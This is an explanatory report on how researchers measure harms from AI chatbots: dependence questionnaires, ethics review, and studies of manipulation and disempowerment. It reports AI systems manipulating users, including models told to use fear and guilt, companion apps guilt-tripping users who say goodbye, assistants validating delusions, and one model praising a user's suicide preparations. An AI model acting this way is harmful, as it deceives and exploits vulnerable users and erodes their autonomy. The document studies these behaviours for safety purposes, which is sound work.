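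A university ethics committee reviewed this project in advance and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and accused the team of psychological manipulation. They said the researchers had later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. According to the moderators, the university replied that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

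Neither team asked the affected users how distressed they were, so nobody knows whether the university was right about trauma. In the Facebook case, the effect on people's words was smaller than the effect on distress that Paing and colleagues considered negligible, though words are only a rough guide to feelings. A board that looked only at average distress would have had little reason to object. But much of the anger was about what the National Research Council calls dignitary harm, the injury of losing one's privacy or the choice to take part.

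The council thinks deception seldom insults people deeply, and that deception alone should not put a study above minimal risk. That is easier to accept in a laboratory, where people have agreed to take part in a study and learn the truth before they go home. Reddit users had come to the forum to argue with other people, and some had answered an invented story of rape with sympathy or with memories of their own. Learning the truth months later could hurt them. It could also make members trust the forum less, which a questionnaire about one person's mood would not measure.

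### From studies to AI products

The boards' record is a reason to be wary of rating an AI product by imagining what it might do to people. Experienced chairs disagreed about a simple questionnaire, and when researchers collected data, they found that fears about questions on trauma and suicide were exaggerated. A product team has no obvious reason to guess better, and it may underestimate harm instead, since a high rating can delay a launch.

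The low levels of distress are much less transferable to AI systems. Half the participants in the first experiment by Paing and colleagues finished in under nine minutes, while someone may use a companion chatbot every night for months. Study participants have agreed to a described procedure and usually have someone to contact if it goes badly. One of the trauma researchers, quoted in the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Study* (2015), said that they can drop out at any time and are in a safe environment. A chatbot's user may have accepted only its terms of service, much as Facebook's users had. A lonely person upset by a companion chatbot may also go back to it for comfort, whereas someone upset by a survey can stop without losing anything.

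The argument against worrying about eggshell participants is also weaker when many more people are exposed. In Malawi, about 1% of those asked about deaths were very upset. That was 12 people, few enough for a research team to follow up. If a chatbot with ten million users affected the same share, that would be 100,000 people, most of them unknown to the company. The share could be higher if companion chatbots attract people who are already lonely or unwell. Facebook's researchers similarly calculated that the tiny effect they found would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across the whole network.

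The research on suicide may be the most applicable to chatbots, because the participants were also asked about suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that asks a despairing user directly about such thoughts is probably not planting the idea. But the studies tested questions asked under safeguards, and we can't tell from them whether the chatbot's next reply is safe or whether anyone will call for help.

Most of these studies also measured harm mainly by distress or mood, usually soon afterwards. That is reasonable for a questionnaire, but it would miss harm to a chatbot user who feels fine every evening and becomes distressed only when they try to stop using it.

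## Which validated questionnaires measure dependence on AI companions and assistants?

Researchers now have many questionnaires for detecting dependence that a question about mood would miss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a psychiatrist's review, counts at least seven and leaves out several newer ones. In most of them, people rate how strongly they agree with a list of statements, and the researcher adds up the ratings. A risk assessor would want to know whether any total marks the point at which a habit becomes a moderate or severe harm.

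### How researchers validate a questionnaire

To develop a dependence questionnaire, a team first writes more statements than it needs. Experts and a few ordinary users check the wording, and several hundred people then rate every statement. The team uses *factor analysis* to find which ratings rise and fall together. For example, people who call their chatbot a companion may also tend to say that it makes them feel less alone, while rating statements about work quite differently. The companion and work statements then form separate groups, called factors. The team discards statements that fit no group and checks the grouping with new participants.

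Statements within a factor should also agree with one another. Researchers usually express this agreement as Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as it improves, and they commonly accept anything above 0.7. For *k* statements with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is roughly

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even if its statements are only weakly correlated. Five statements need an average correlation of about 0.55 for an alpha of 0.86, but twenty need only about 0.23.

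Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so the team must give the questionnaire to the same people twice to check whether their scores are stable. The team also compares the scores with measures of related problems, such as loneliness, and checks that the questionnaire works the same way in different groups. If boys and girls understand a statement differently, their average scores may differ even when they are equally dependent.

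Setting a cut-off is the validation step that matters most for severity. Clinicians interview and diagnose people without seeing their scores, and researchers then find the score that best separates those with the condition from those without it. Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, used the PHQ-2, a two-question depression questionnaire with a cut-off set this way. A score of 3 or more out of 6 picks up about 83% of people with major depression and correctly clears about 92% of those without it. These rates let an assessor estimate the number of false alarms, which is high. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed, the questionnaire would flag 83 of the 100 and also 72 people who are not depressed.

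The GAD-7, the anxiety questionnaire in the same study, has cut-offs at 5, 10 and 15 points for mild, moderate and severe symptoms. A dependence scale with similar cut-offs would be a good start toward rating severity.

### Scales of reliance and attachment

*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale for users of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The researchers began with 26 statements about feeling understood by the system, bonding with it, getting work done and relying on it for decisions. They analysed answers from 526 adults in the UK, using half the sample to find the factors and the other half to check them. They kept 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 6.

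Six of the twelve statements measure *instrumental dependency*, for example "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy". The other six measure *relationship dependency*, for example "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". Alpha was 0.84 for the first group and 0.91 for the second. The second figure may be slightly inflated, because two of the six statements are nearly identical and both begin "It helps me feel less alone". The two kinds of dependency overlap considerably, but a model that treated them as one fitted the answers much worse.

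The evidence on stability comes from Turkey. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, tested the scale on 387 adults, nearly all of them university-educated, and retested 55 of them a week later. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.81). The team considers this adequate, and it probably is for comparing groups, but it is rather imprecise for rating one person. If all the change over the week was measurement error, someone's true score could lie about one standard deviation above or below the measured one, which could easily put them in the wrong severity category. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) adds a Spanish translation and cites an Arabic one.

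Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, designed the AI Chatbot Emotional Dependence scale to separate emotional dependence from time spent and from use for tasks. Its five statements are about turning to chatbots for comfort, relief and a feeling of being understood. The sample of 5,855 Chinese adolescents is by far the largest in this section. *Emotional dependence on AI chatbots*, which describes the same scale, reports an alpha of 0.89 and finds that the statements work equivalently across sexes and stages of schooling. Scores correlated at 0.67 with a general measure of chatbot dependence, which means the two measures share about 45% of their variation, so the scale only partly separates emotional dependence from general dependence.

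Other researchers start from attachment, the psychology of close bonds. The AI Attachment Scale by Cheng and Yu (2026) has 15 statements on emotional support, distress at separation, and the chatbot as a "secure base", meaning a dependable presence to return to. Cheng and Yu used samples of 531 and 375 people. Those who were anxious in human relationships tended to be more attached to AI, and those who avoided closeness tended to be less attached. Only separation distress is close to dependence, because people can get emotional support from a chatbot, as they do from a friend, without having trouble being apart from it.

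The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale is shorter. *Beyond Overlap*, a later study that used it, reports seven statements, including "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection", and an alpha of 0.82.

*Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025) presents a scale for machine companionship, defined as a connection that develops over time and that people value for its own sake and experience as positive. A high score is therefore not evidence of harm. Banks developed the scale from 44 candidate statements rated by 467 people, and a second sample of 249 supported its two factors, "Eudaimonic Exchange" and "Connective Coordination".

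Researchers have tested most of the dependence scales on students or general chatbot users, so the same statements may not work equally well for people whose main use of AI is a relationship. Even in Banks's study, the first 400 participants, who all used AI for social purposes, mostly named general-purpose assistants. Banks therefore recruited another 100 people who used Character.AI or Replika and 20 more from online forums.

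### Scales modelled on addiction

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale adapts the criteria for internet gaming disorder, which American psychiatrists list as a condition needing further study. Its 11 statements cover preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance (needing more and more), loss of control, conflict with other activities and use to change one's mood. According to Vasiliu, the scale showed good reliability, including over time, in a sample of 1,040 Taiwanese adults. Scores rose with time spent on ChatGPT and with depression. Vasiliu gives the possible totals as 11 to 55, but 11 statements rated from 1 to 4 can total at most 44, so the scoring needs checking before it is used to set severity levels.

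In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale for Chinese college students*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 64 students how dependent they felt on conversational AI, then interviewed the 31 who scored above the group's average. They used these interviews and earlier addiction scales to write 51 statements in eight groups, which they tested on 547 students. The 20 statements that remained form four dimensions: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impacts. A second sample of 687 students supported this structure.

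Two of the original eight groups, "virtual intimacy" and "cognitive outsourcing", were more specific to AI, but neither remained a separate dimension. Alpha was between 0.88 and 0.94 for the four dimensions but only 0.86 for the whole questionnaire. With 20 statements, an alpha of 0.86 implies that the average correlation between them is weak, so a single total may combine rather different problems. Chen and colleagues also found that withdrawal and negative impacts were more closely linked to poor adjustment than the other two dimensions were. Two students with the same total could therefore be in quite different states, one mostly using AI to cheer up and the other neglecting friends.

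Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, combined addiction with other ideas in a 22-item scale, AIDep-22. It covers emotional dependence, functional dependence, cognitive dependence and loss of control. They tested it on two samples of 400 students and report an alpha of 0.87. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* later confirmed the four factors in a separate study. Wu and colleagues distinguish loss of control from heavy use, since a student may use AI intensively for a project without being dependent. The total score alone doesn't show this distinction, because happily delegating everything to AI also raises a student's score.

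The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (AICDS) has eight statements about problems such as trusting a chatbot too much, consulting it compulsively and struggling without it. Barrios and colleagues translated it into Spanish and gave it to 200 university students in Paraguay. The statements formed a single factor with an alpha of 0.83. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored slightly higher, but the difference disappeared after the team adjusted for their backgrounds and studies, and scores were not significantly linked to depression. A high score on this scale therefore cannot be used as a proxy for poor mental health, although the study does not show that dependence is harmless, since the sample was small and answered only once. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety and Psychological Resilience*, which used the same eight statements, treats the scores as a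 degree of reliance and not as evidence of addiction.

None of the scales in the table below appears to have a cut-off tested against clinical judgement. The last column lists other tests that the papers discussed here do not report, though later studies may report some of them.

| Scale | What it measures | Who took part | Other missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-D12 | Reliance for decisions; social bond | 526 UK adults; 387 Turkish adults | Equivalence across groups |
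| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | Loss of control, withdrawal, mood change, negative impacts | 547 and 687 Chinese students | Stability; equivalence across groups |
| AI Chatbot Emotional Dependence | Comfort, relief, feeling understood | 5,855 Chinese adolescents | Stability |
| AIDep-22 | Emotional, functional and cognitive reliance; loss of control | Two samples of 400 Chinese students | Stability; equivalence across groups |
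| AICDS, Spanish version | General reliance on chatbots | 200 students in Paraguay | Stability; equivalence across groups |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Signs of addiction | 1,040 Taiwanese adults | Equivalence across groups |
| AI Attachment Scale | Support, separation distress, secure base | 531 and 375 people | Stability; equivalence across groups |
| Machine companionship scale | A connection the user values | 467 and 249 people who use AI socially | Stability; equivalence across groups |

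Chen and colleagues include "measurement invariance tests", which check whether a questionnaire works the same way across groups, in the heading of their second study but report none in its results.

### Is dependence an addiction?

Researchers disagree about what these scales should measure. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* defines dependence on generative AI as uncontrollable overuse that harms daily life and well-being. Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that dependence need not be dysfunctional, because someone may rely on a language model for efficiency or emotional support in a way that suits them. They worry that applying clinical criteria would mislabel useful habits as symptoms.

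There is a good argument for borrowing from addiction research. Repeatedly trying and failing to stop is a sign of trouble whatever the activity, and clinicians already know how to ask about it. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and accept that several found signs of tolerance, withdrawal and compulsive use.

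Critics object that most scales assume the addiction model without testing it. Criteria developed for gambling may miss what is distinctive about a chatbot, because gambling machines do not respond to a player's feelings or simulate understanding. A researcher who asks only about tolerance and withdrawal will not discover that a user has come to prefer the chatbot to other people. Vasiliu warns of "conceptual tautology", in which researchers infer an AI addiction from questions they modelled on other addictions.

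Chen and colleagues, for example, drew on a well-known social media addiction scale when writing their questionnaire, then used the same scale as one of the measures their questionnaire should agree with. The two did agree, but partly because one was based on the other.

The evidence for the opposing view has a flaw too. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that several statements resembling the symptoms of internet addiction failed their statistical checks, and they take this as a sign that dependence on language models is something new. However, all seven statements that failed the first check were reverse-worded, meaning that agreement indicated less dependence. One, for example, was about spending only as much time as needed. People often have trouble with reverse-worded statements, and only one of the original eight passed. That one failed in the Turkish version, which Coşkun Aslan and colleagues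 attribute partly to its negative wording. The statements may therefore have failed because of how they were phrased, which would make the result weak evidence that dependence on language models differs from internet addiction.

Even real distress at losing a chatbot can be read as a sign of either addiction or ordinary attachment. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users on an online forum expressed grief, anger and a sense of loss. Vasiliu compares these reactions to withdrawal but notes that they do not amount to a diagnosis. They also resemble what people feel when a relationship ends, which people would not normally call an addiction.

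The wider field has not settled on either approach. Of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, 20 involved university students and 17 came from China. They searched in July 2025, before most of the scales in the table appeared, but the problems they found are still relevant. One study's scale included both "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", so someone who could not stop might get the same score as someone who felt close to the system. Another scale had a factor called "functional dependence" that mainly measured trust in the system's answers. A study of Replika users borrowed seven statements from a scale for fast food addiction. The reviewers also found researchers using a scale validated for one kind of dependence to measure another, so two studies can report the same measure while discussing different problems.

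Combining scales does not solve this by itself. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, combined several dependence and addiction scales and had to remove overlapping statements.

### Two contented heavy users

The choice between these approaches can determine whether a person counts as dependent. The table shows how two invented people might respond to statements from different scales. One is the man who talks to a companion chatbot every night, has stopped answering his friends and says he is happier than before. The other is an equally contented shop owner who asks an AI assistant about nearly every decision, from prices to holidays. The two statements on anxiety and cutting down come from *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI Dependence*, which adapted a smartphone addiction scale.

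| Statement | Type of scale | The man | The shop owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" | LLM-D12, relationship | Agrees | Disagrees |
| "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" | LLM-D12, instrumental | Disagrees | Agrees |
| "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first" | AIDep-22, cognitive | Disagrees | Agrees |
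| "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence" | Addiction, withdrawal | Has to guess | Has to guess |
| Has tried to spend less time on AI and failed | Addiction, loss of control | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| Finds the connection rewarding in itself | Companionship | Agrees | Disagrees |

Suppose a man who uses a chatbot chooses "agree" for five of the LLM-D12 relationship statements and "disagree" for the reverse-worded one about using the system solely as a tool. He scores 30 out of 36, while the UK sample averaged about 14. He may still score low on an addiction scale, because he has never tried to cut down and so has no failed attempts to report, and he has not been without the chatbot long enough to know how he would feel.

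If he tries to stop in July and cannot, his answer about cutting down will change, although he is using the chatbot exactly as much as he did in June. His relationship score may stay the same. LLM-D12 therefore cannot distinguish a contented user from one who feels trapped, while an addiction scale can miss a user who is trapped but hasn't yet tried to leave. On a companionship scale, his June score would look like a good outcome.

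The shop owner's high instrumental score is just as ambiguous. She may be delegating sensibly, as people do with calculators, or losing the ability to decide for herself. It is a warning sign if she agrees that she does not think first, but Yankouskaya and colleagues point out that users may not see their dependency as a problem even if it affects their autonomy.

Dagnino and colleagues would separate how much people use AI from whether it impairs them. They consider use problematic when it causes real impairment, loss of control or distress, but not because of reliance or attachment alone. By that standard, the shop owner's use probably isn't problematic. The man is harder to classify, because someone has to decide whether losing touch with his friends is an impairment if he doesn't mind.

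### The missing cut-offs

Barrios and colleagues state that the AICDS has no clinical cut-off, so they treat its scores as degrees of dependence, not as categories. Vasiliu gives no cut-off for any of the seven instruments in the review and notes that researchers mostly interpret higher scores as more severe. Wu and colleagues go further and call AIDep-22 a "diagnostic tool", although they compared it with students' academic confidence and AI use, not with clinical diagnoses. Wei and colleagues say their five statements support screening, which also requires a cut-off.

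The main obstacle to validating a cut-off is the lack of an agreed condition to test it against. Neither of the main psychiatric manuals recognises an AI addiction or dependence. Vasiliu's review provisionally lists four features: loss of control, impaired functioning, emotional reliance, and continued use despite known harm. But it ranks dependence as more severe than "problematic use", which involves impairment or distress, while allowing that dependence may involve no clear impairment. Under that ranking, the contented shop owner could count as a more severe case than someone who was losing their job because of their chatbot use.

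Clinicians can recognise harm in individual cases without an official diagnosis. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, which is not extreme, but his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace them with two sisterly characters and drop the theme of love, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. A questionnaire about sleep and work would probably have identified his problem, even though one about hours of use might have missed it.

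Researchers could set a threshold for severe dependence by comparing questionnaire scores with clinicians' judgements. They would need to recruit several hundred people, including many who use companions heavily, and have clinicians assess each person's sleep, work and relationships without seeing their scores. Until someone does this, a team could count the top 10% of scores as "severe", but that cutoff would be arbitrary. The same share of users would count as severe even if everyone's dependence doubled.

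A product team can learn more from responses to individual questionnaire items than from an untested total score. If 8% of users say they have tried to cut down and failed, the meaning is clear, and the team can check whether the figure falls after a design change. Because this figure leaves out users who have never tried to cut down, the team could also ask volunteers to go a week without the chatbot and record changes in their mood, sleep and contact with friends.

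## How are manipulation and loss of autonomy measured?

Researchers can ask people whether they have tried and failed to use a chatbot less. Asking whether a chatbot has manipulated them is much less useful, because manipulation often works only while its target doesn't notice it. Someone a chatbot has steered into a bad investment may sincerely say they thought it over and changed their mind. Conversely, someone who has fairly lost an argument may feel tricked.

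Experiments at Google DeepMind suggest that people notice little when an AI model tries to manipulate them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a public policy with a model that had secret instructions to persuade them to take one side. For some participants, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. Participants later rated the model's helpfulness out of five, and the average was 4.24 with the tactics and 4.25 without them. Both groups also tended to agree that the model's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves.

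Researchers measure manipulation by observing behaviour, and they need two separate figures. *Propensity* is how often a system attempts manipulation. *Efficacy* is how often people change a belief or an action as a result of those attempts.

### Attempts and effects

The DeepMind team tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another third chatted with a model that had the same kind of goal but was not told to use those cues, and was told not to deceive anyone. The rest read one-sided cards. Everyone then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

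To measure propensity, the team had another language model search the policy conversations for eight cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and turning people against an out-group. The policy results, with percentages worked out from the team's published counts, were as follows:

| What participants met | Replies with a manipulative cue | Strengthened their view | Reversed their view | Agreed to sign a petition | Donated |
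|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with orders to use the cues | 30.3% | 56% | 49% | 40% | 15% |
| Model with only the goal | 8.8% | 55% | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| Cards | – | 47% | 31% | 34% | 12% |

Both versions of the model changed more opinions and won more signatures than the cards did, though the difference in donations was not statistically significant. One version used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other but was not significantly more effective. An assessor who had only the first column would have expected a large difference in harm between them.

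One explanation is that ordinary arguments caused most of the changes of mind. The efficacy figures include every change, whether the person responded to a good argument or a scare story. The team also looked at individual cues. People's views tended to shift less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because someone wasn't being persuaded.

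The results varied considerably by subject. With investments, 62% of people who started with the opposing view reversed it after talking to the model that was given only a goal, compared with 35% of those who read cards. With supplements, that version of the model strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did (50% against 58%), and here ordering the model to manipulate did raise reversals, from 41% to 55%. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure. A likelihood measured in one setting may therefore poorly predict the likelihood in another.

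The team could not ethically cause serious harm, so the funds and supplements were fictitious and participants learned the truth afterwards. The experiments show that a model can change what people think and do over a few minutes. They don't measure how many people a manipulative chatbot would harm, and they leave out companionship. Akbulut and colleagues would answer that attempted manipulation is itself a harm, because it disrespects a person's ability to reason even if it fails. That is a reasonable moral position, but an assessor who adopts it has to rate the severity of attempts that had no effect.

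Attempts are also hard to count reliably, despite the precise figure of 8.8%. The language model's labels were about 95% accurate on clear examples, but they matched people's labels only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult replies. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is complete agreement and about 0 is no more than chance would produce. On a small number of the difficult replies, it was 0.15 between experts and the language model and −0.05 between experts and laypeople. Experts and laypeople therefore agreed no better than chance on these borderline cases.

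### What happens after a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined chatbots' replies to users who say goodbye. It measured both how often chatbots use manipulation (propensity) and how well it works (efficacy). Because these users have said they intend to leave, researchers can see whether the reply changes what they do.

They first audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages and then sent a standard goodbye. Two people checked the replies to the goodbye for six manipulative tactics and agreed almost perfectly. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. Flourish, a wellness app, used none in 200 replies, so these tactics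 are evidently not inevitable in companion apps.

To estimate exposure, an assessor also needs to know how often users say goodbye, because many leave without doing so. In records from two chatbots and an earlier experiment, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell. If chatbots replied manipulatively to those farewells at the average rate found in the audit, about 4% to 9% of all conversations would include a manipulative reply. Farewells were more common in long conversations, so the most involved users would probably receive manipulative replies more often.

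To measure how well manipulative replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie responded with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or continue.

| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
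| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Some of the other replies provoked anger and a few sharp messages. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite to the AI, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

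An extra 82 seconds is at most a minor harm. Repeated every night for a year, it would add up to about eight hours, but the experiment covered only one goodbye, and regular users might learn to ignore the tactic. Unlike a neutral farewell, the "one more thing" reply also invites an answer, so part of the difference may be ordinary conversation. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the effect was the same after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, which suggests that the tactic does not depend on a close bond.

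In the final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. They rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than a neutral one, but it made them no more inclined to give up the app or complain about it. The reply that described grabbing the user's arm put many people off. A company that monitored only complaints and cancellations would therefore remove the crude tactics and leave the one that kept people on the app longest. The experiment also suggests that asking people about manipulation can work if the question is direct and they are reading the exchange rather than taking part in it.

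### Coding companion conversations

Experiments last minutes, so researchers also study people's everyday conversations with chatbots. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, developed a coding scheme for conversations with AI companions. One part lists 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI settle an emotional question or saying that nobody else can meet one's needs. The other lists 35 relational harms, from distress to divorce. Coders may record a harm only if the conversation links it to the AI, so a user's mention of loneliness is not enough by itself.

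The team applied the scheme to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. Three to five coders read each history, labelled every message independently and then discussed their disagreements. The team kept the labels that a majority supported. Before discussion, the median Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, far higher than in DeepMind's difficult cases. Thirteen of the harms never appeared in the final data, so coders' agreement on them is unknown.

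At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five people's histories contained about 60% of those messages. Relational harm appeared in 10.5% of the histories. The coders recorded a loss of autonomy just twice.

The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it may seem, because the two most common behaviours, treating the AI as a real companion and telling it about one's private life, are what people use these apps for. Nguyen and colleagues state that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm. The histories also came from volunteers, and many were very short. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours. Coders could hardly see someone returning compulsively in so short a record, and they found one instance of it in the whole collection.

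Language models could do some of this reading. The team tested three as detectors, and at least one version performed satisfactorily on 12 of the 14 behaviours. The two exceptions were compulsive return and saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people, which are among the most important behaviours for an assessor to catch. The test was also easier than real use, because one test message in five contained the behaviour, whereas claims that only the AI can meet one's needs occurred 16 times in 12,726 messages. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would raise about 127 false alarms in the search for those 16 cases.

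### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, has used language models to rate conversations on a much larger scale. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at the company and two other institutions, covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They can't see a user's real values in a transcript, so they mainly rate the *potential* for disempowerment, on four levels:

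| Level | Beliefs about reality | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AI corrects misunderstandings | AI helps users clarify their own values | User stays in control |
| Mild | AI flatters or lets small errors pass | User sometimes asks for its opinion | User asks about minor decisions |
| Moderate | AI validates questionable beliefs | AI becomes the arbiter of right and wrong | User regularly delegates some significant decisions |
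| Severe | AI confirms delusions or invents facts | User systematically hands over moral judgement | User hands over many decisions across areas of life |

These levels are more specific than "noticeable" or "significant" harm. But the column on beliefs mostly rates the AI's behavior, while the severe levels in the other two columns rate the user's. A severe rating can therefore reflect a dangerous chatbot or a very deferential user, and doesn't necessarily mean that the user was severely harmed.

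Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but both were above 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software. Signs of serious vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations.

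At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Someone who has three conversations a day would average about 0.8 of these a year. A few people probably have many and most have none, but the researchers analysed each conversation separately and could not count users.

They also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. In 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Typically, they had sent a message that Claude drafted, regretted it and written something like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case for value judgements, which is unsurprising because they relied on users recognising the problem and returning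 to the same conversation to say so. The figures are probably underestimates because this method, like self-report, misses users who don't recognise the problem.

Users' ratings were even less help in finding these conversations. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had come to believe something false. Approval fell below average only when users had come to regret their actions. The share of these rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves feedback had changed.

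The reported evidence that the ratings are reliable is that over 95% were within one level of a human's rating. On a four-level scale, this is a weak test, because a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except "severe".

Another limit is that rating each conversation separately can understate how much a person relies on an assistant. If the shop owner who asks about nearly every decision did so in a single conversation, its rating for actions might well be severe. If she starts a new conversation for each decision, every one might be rated mild, even though she relies on the assistant just as much.

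### Simulated users

It would be unethical to ask suicidal people to try an untested chatbot, so *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used invented users. The study began with 18 reported cases in which conversations with AI had apparently contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide, with three cases of each. The language model GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, gender, income and circumstances. It then wrote messages in which each user got worse, following the stages clinicians use to describe how such conditions develop. In one addiction scenario, a child first chats about her puppy and later can't stop crying when the chatbot is unavailable.

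The team sent these messages to four models from 2024 and 2025 and collected 157,054 exchanges. They used another model, GPT-5-mini, to rate whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It rated 37% of the replies as making things worse and 53% as making them better. On average, 87% of GPT-5's replies were helpful, compared with 26% for Euryale, a model that people often use for role-play. Of the replies that weren't neutral, 55% made things worse in the addiction scenarios, 50% in the psychosis scenarios and 34% in the suicide scenarios.

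The models did worst early on, when the signs were faint, and in the most extreme stage of the homicide scenarios. In one suicide scenario, the user mentioned putting bills on automatic payment and leaving passwords and documents for a niece. Google's Gemma 3 called this practical and brave. A test with only explicit statements of suicidal intent would have missed that failure.

But a simulated user has no mental state for a chatbot to affect. In this study, the user's messages were fixed in advance, so the simulated user got worse however good the replies were. The simulation can show that a model answered badly, but not that a bad answer led to a worse outcome or that a good one would have prevented it. The 37% is therefore a rate of poor replies to simulated crises and can't be used as the likelihood that a user will come to harm.

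GPT-5-mini graded the replies. It was given the scenario and its expected outcome but not the earlier messages, so it could not detect when a harmless-sounding reply was the fiftieth to encourage the same habit. Diffuse harm develops through this kind of repetition. GPT-5's excellent score may also partly reflect similar standards for a good answer, because GPT-5 wrote the users' messages and the grader was a smaller model from the same family.

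DeepMind's researchers ran tests with real people and with language models playing participants. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies to simulated participants when the researchers told the model to use them, and in 22.3% when they gave it only the goal. With real people, the figures were 30.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think that simulated participants behave differently, but they were also free to give the model harsher instructions in the simulations because no real person would read the replies. An assessor who used the simulated rates to predict the rates with real people would have predicted more than double the actual figures.

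Simulated users are more useful for comparing versions of a product. A team can send the same thousand goodbye messages to a companion app before and after an update and check whether manipulative replies became less common.

### Measuring autonomy directly

Psychologists had questionnaires about autonomy before chatbots were widely used. The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, from 2015, includes four statements about frustrated autonomy, the feeling of acting under pressure or obligation. The Index of Autonomous Functioning, from 2012, has 15 statements about whether people's actions fit their values, how curious they are about their reasons for acting, and how easily outside pressure controls them.

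These scales might identify a user who feels trapped by a companion app. They would probably miss the man who stays up every night because his chatbot asks him to, since he feels no pressure and thinks he is doing what he wants. The shop owner may agree that her decisions reflect her values because she approved each one, even if she no longer questions the advice.

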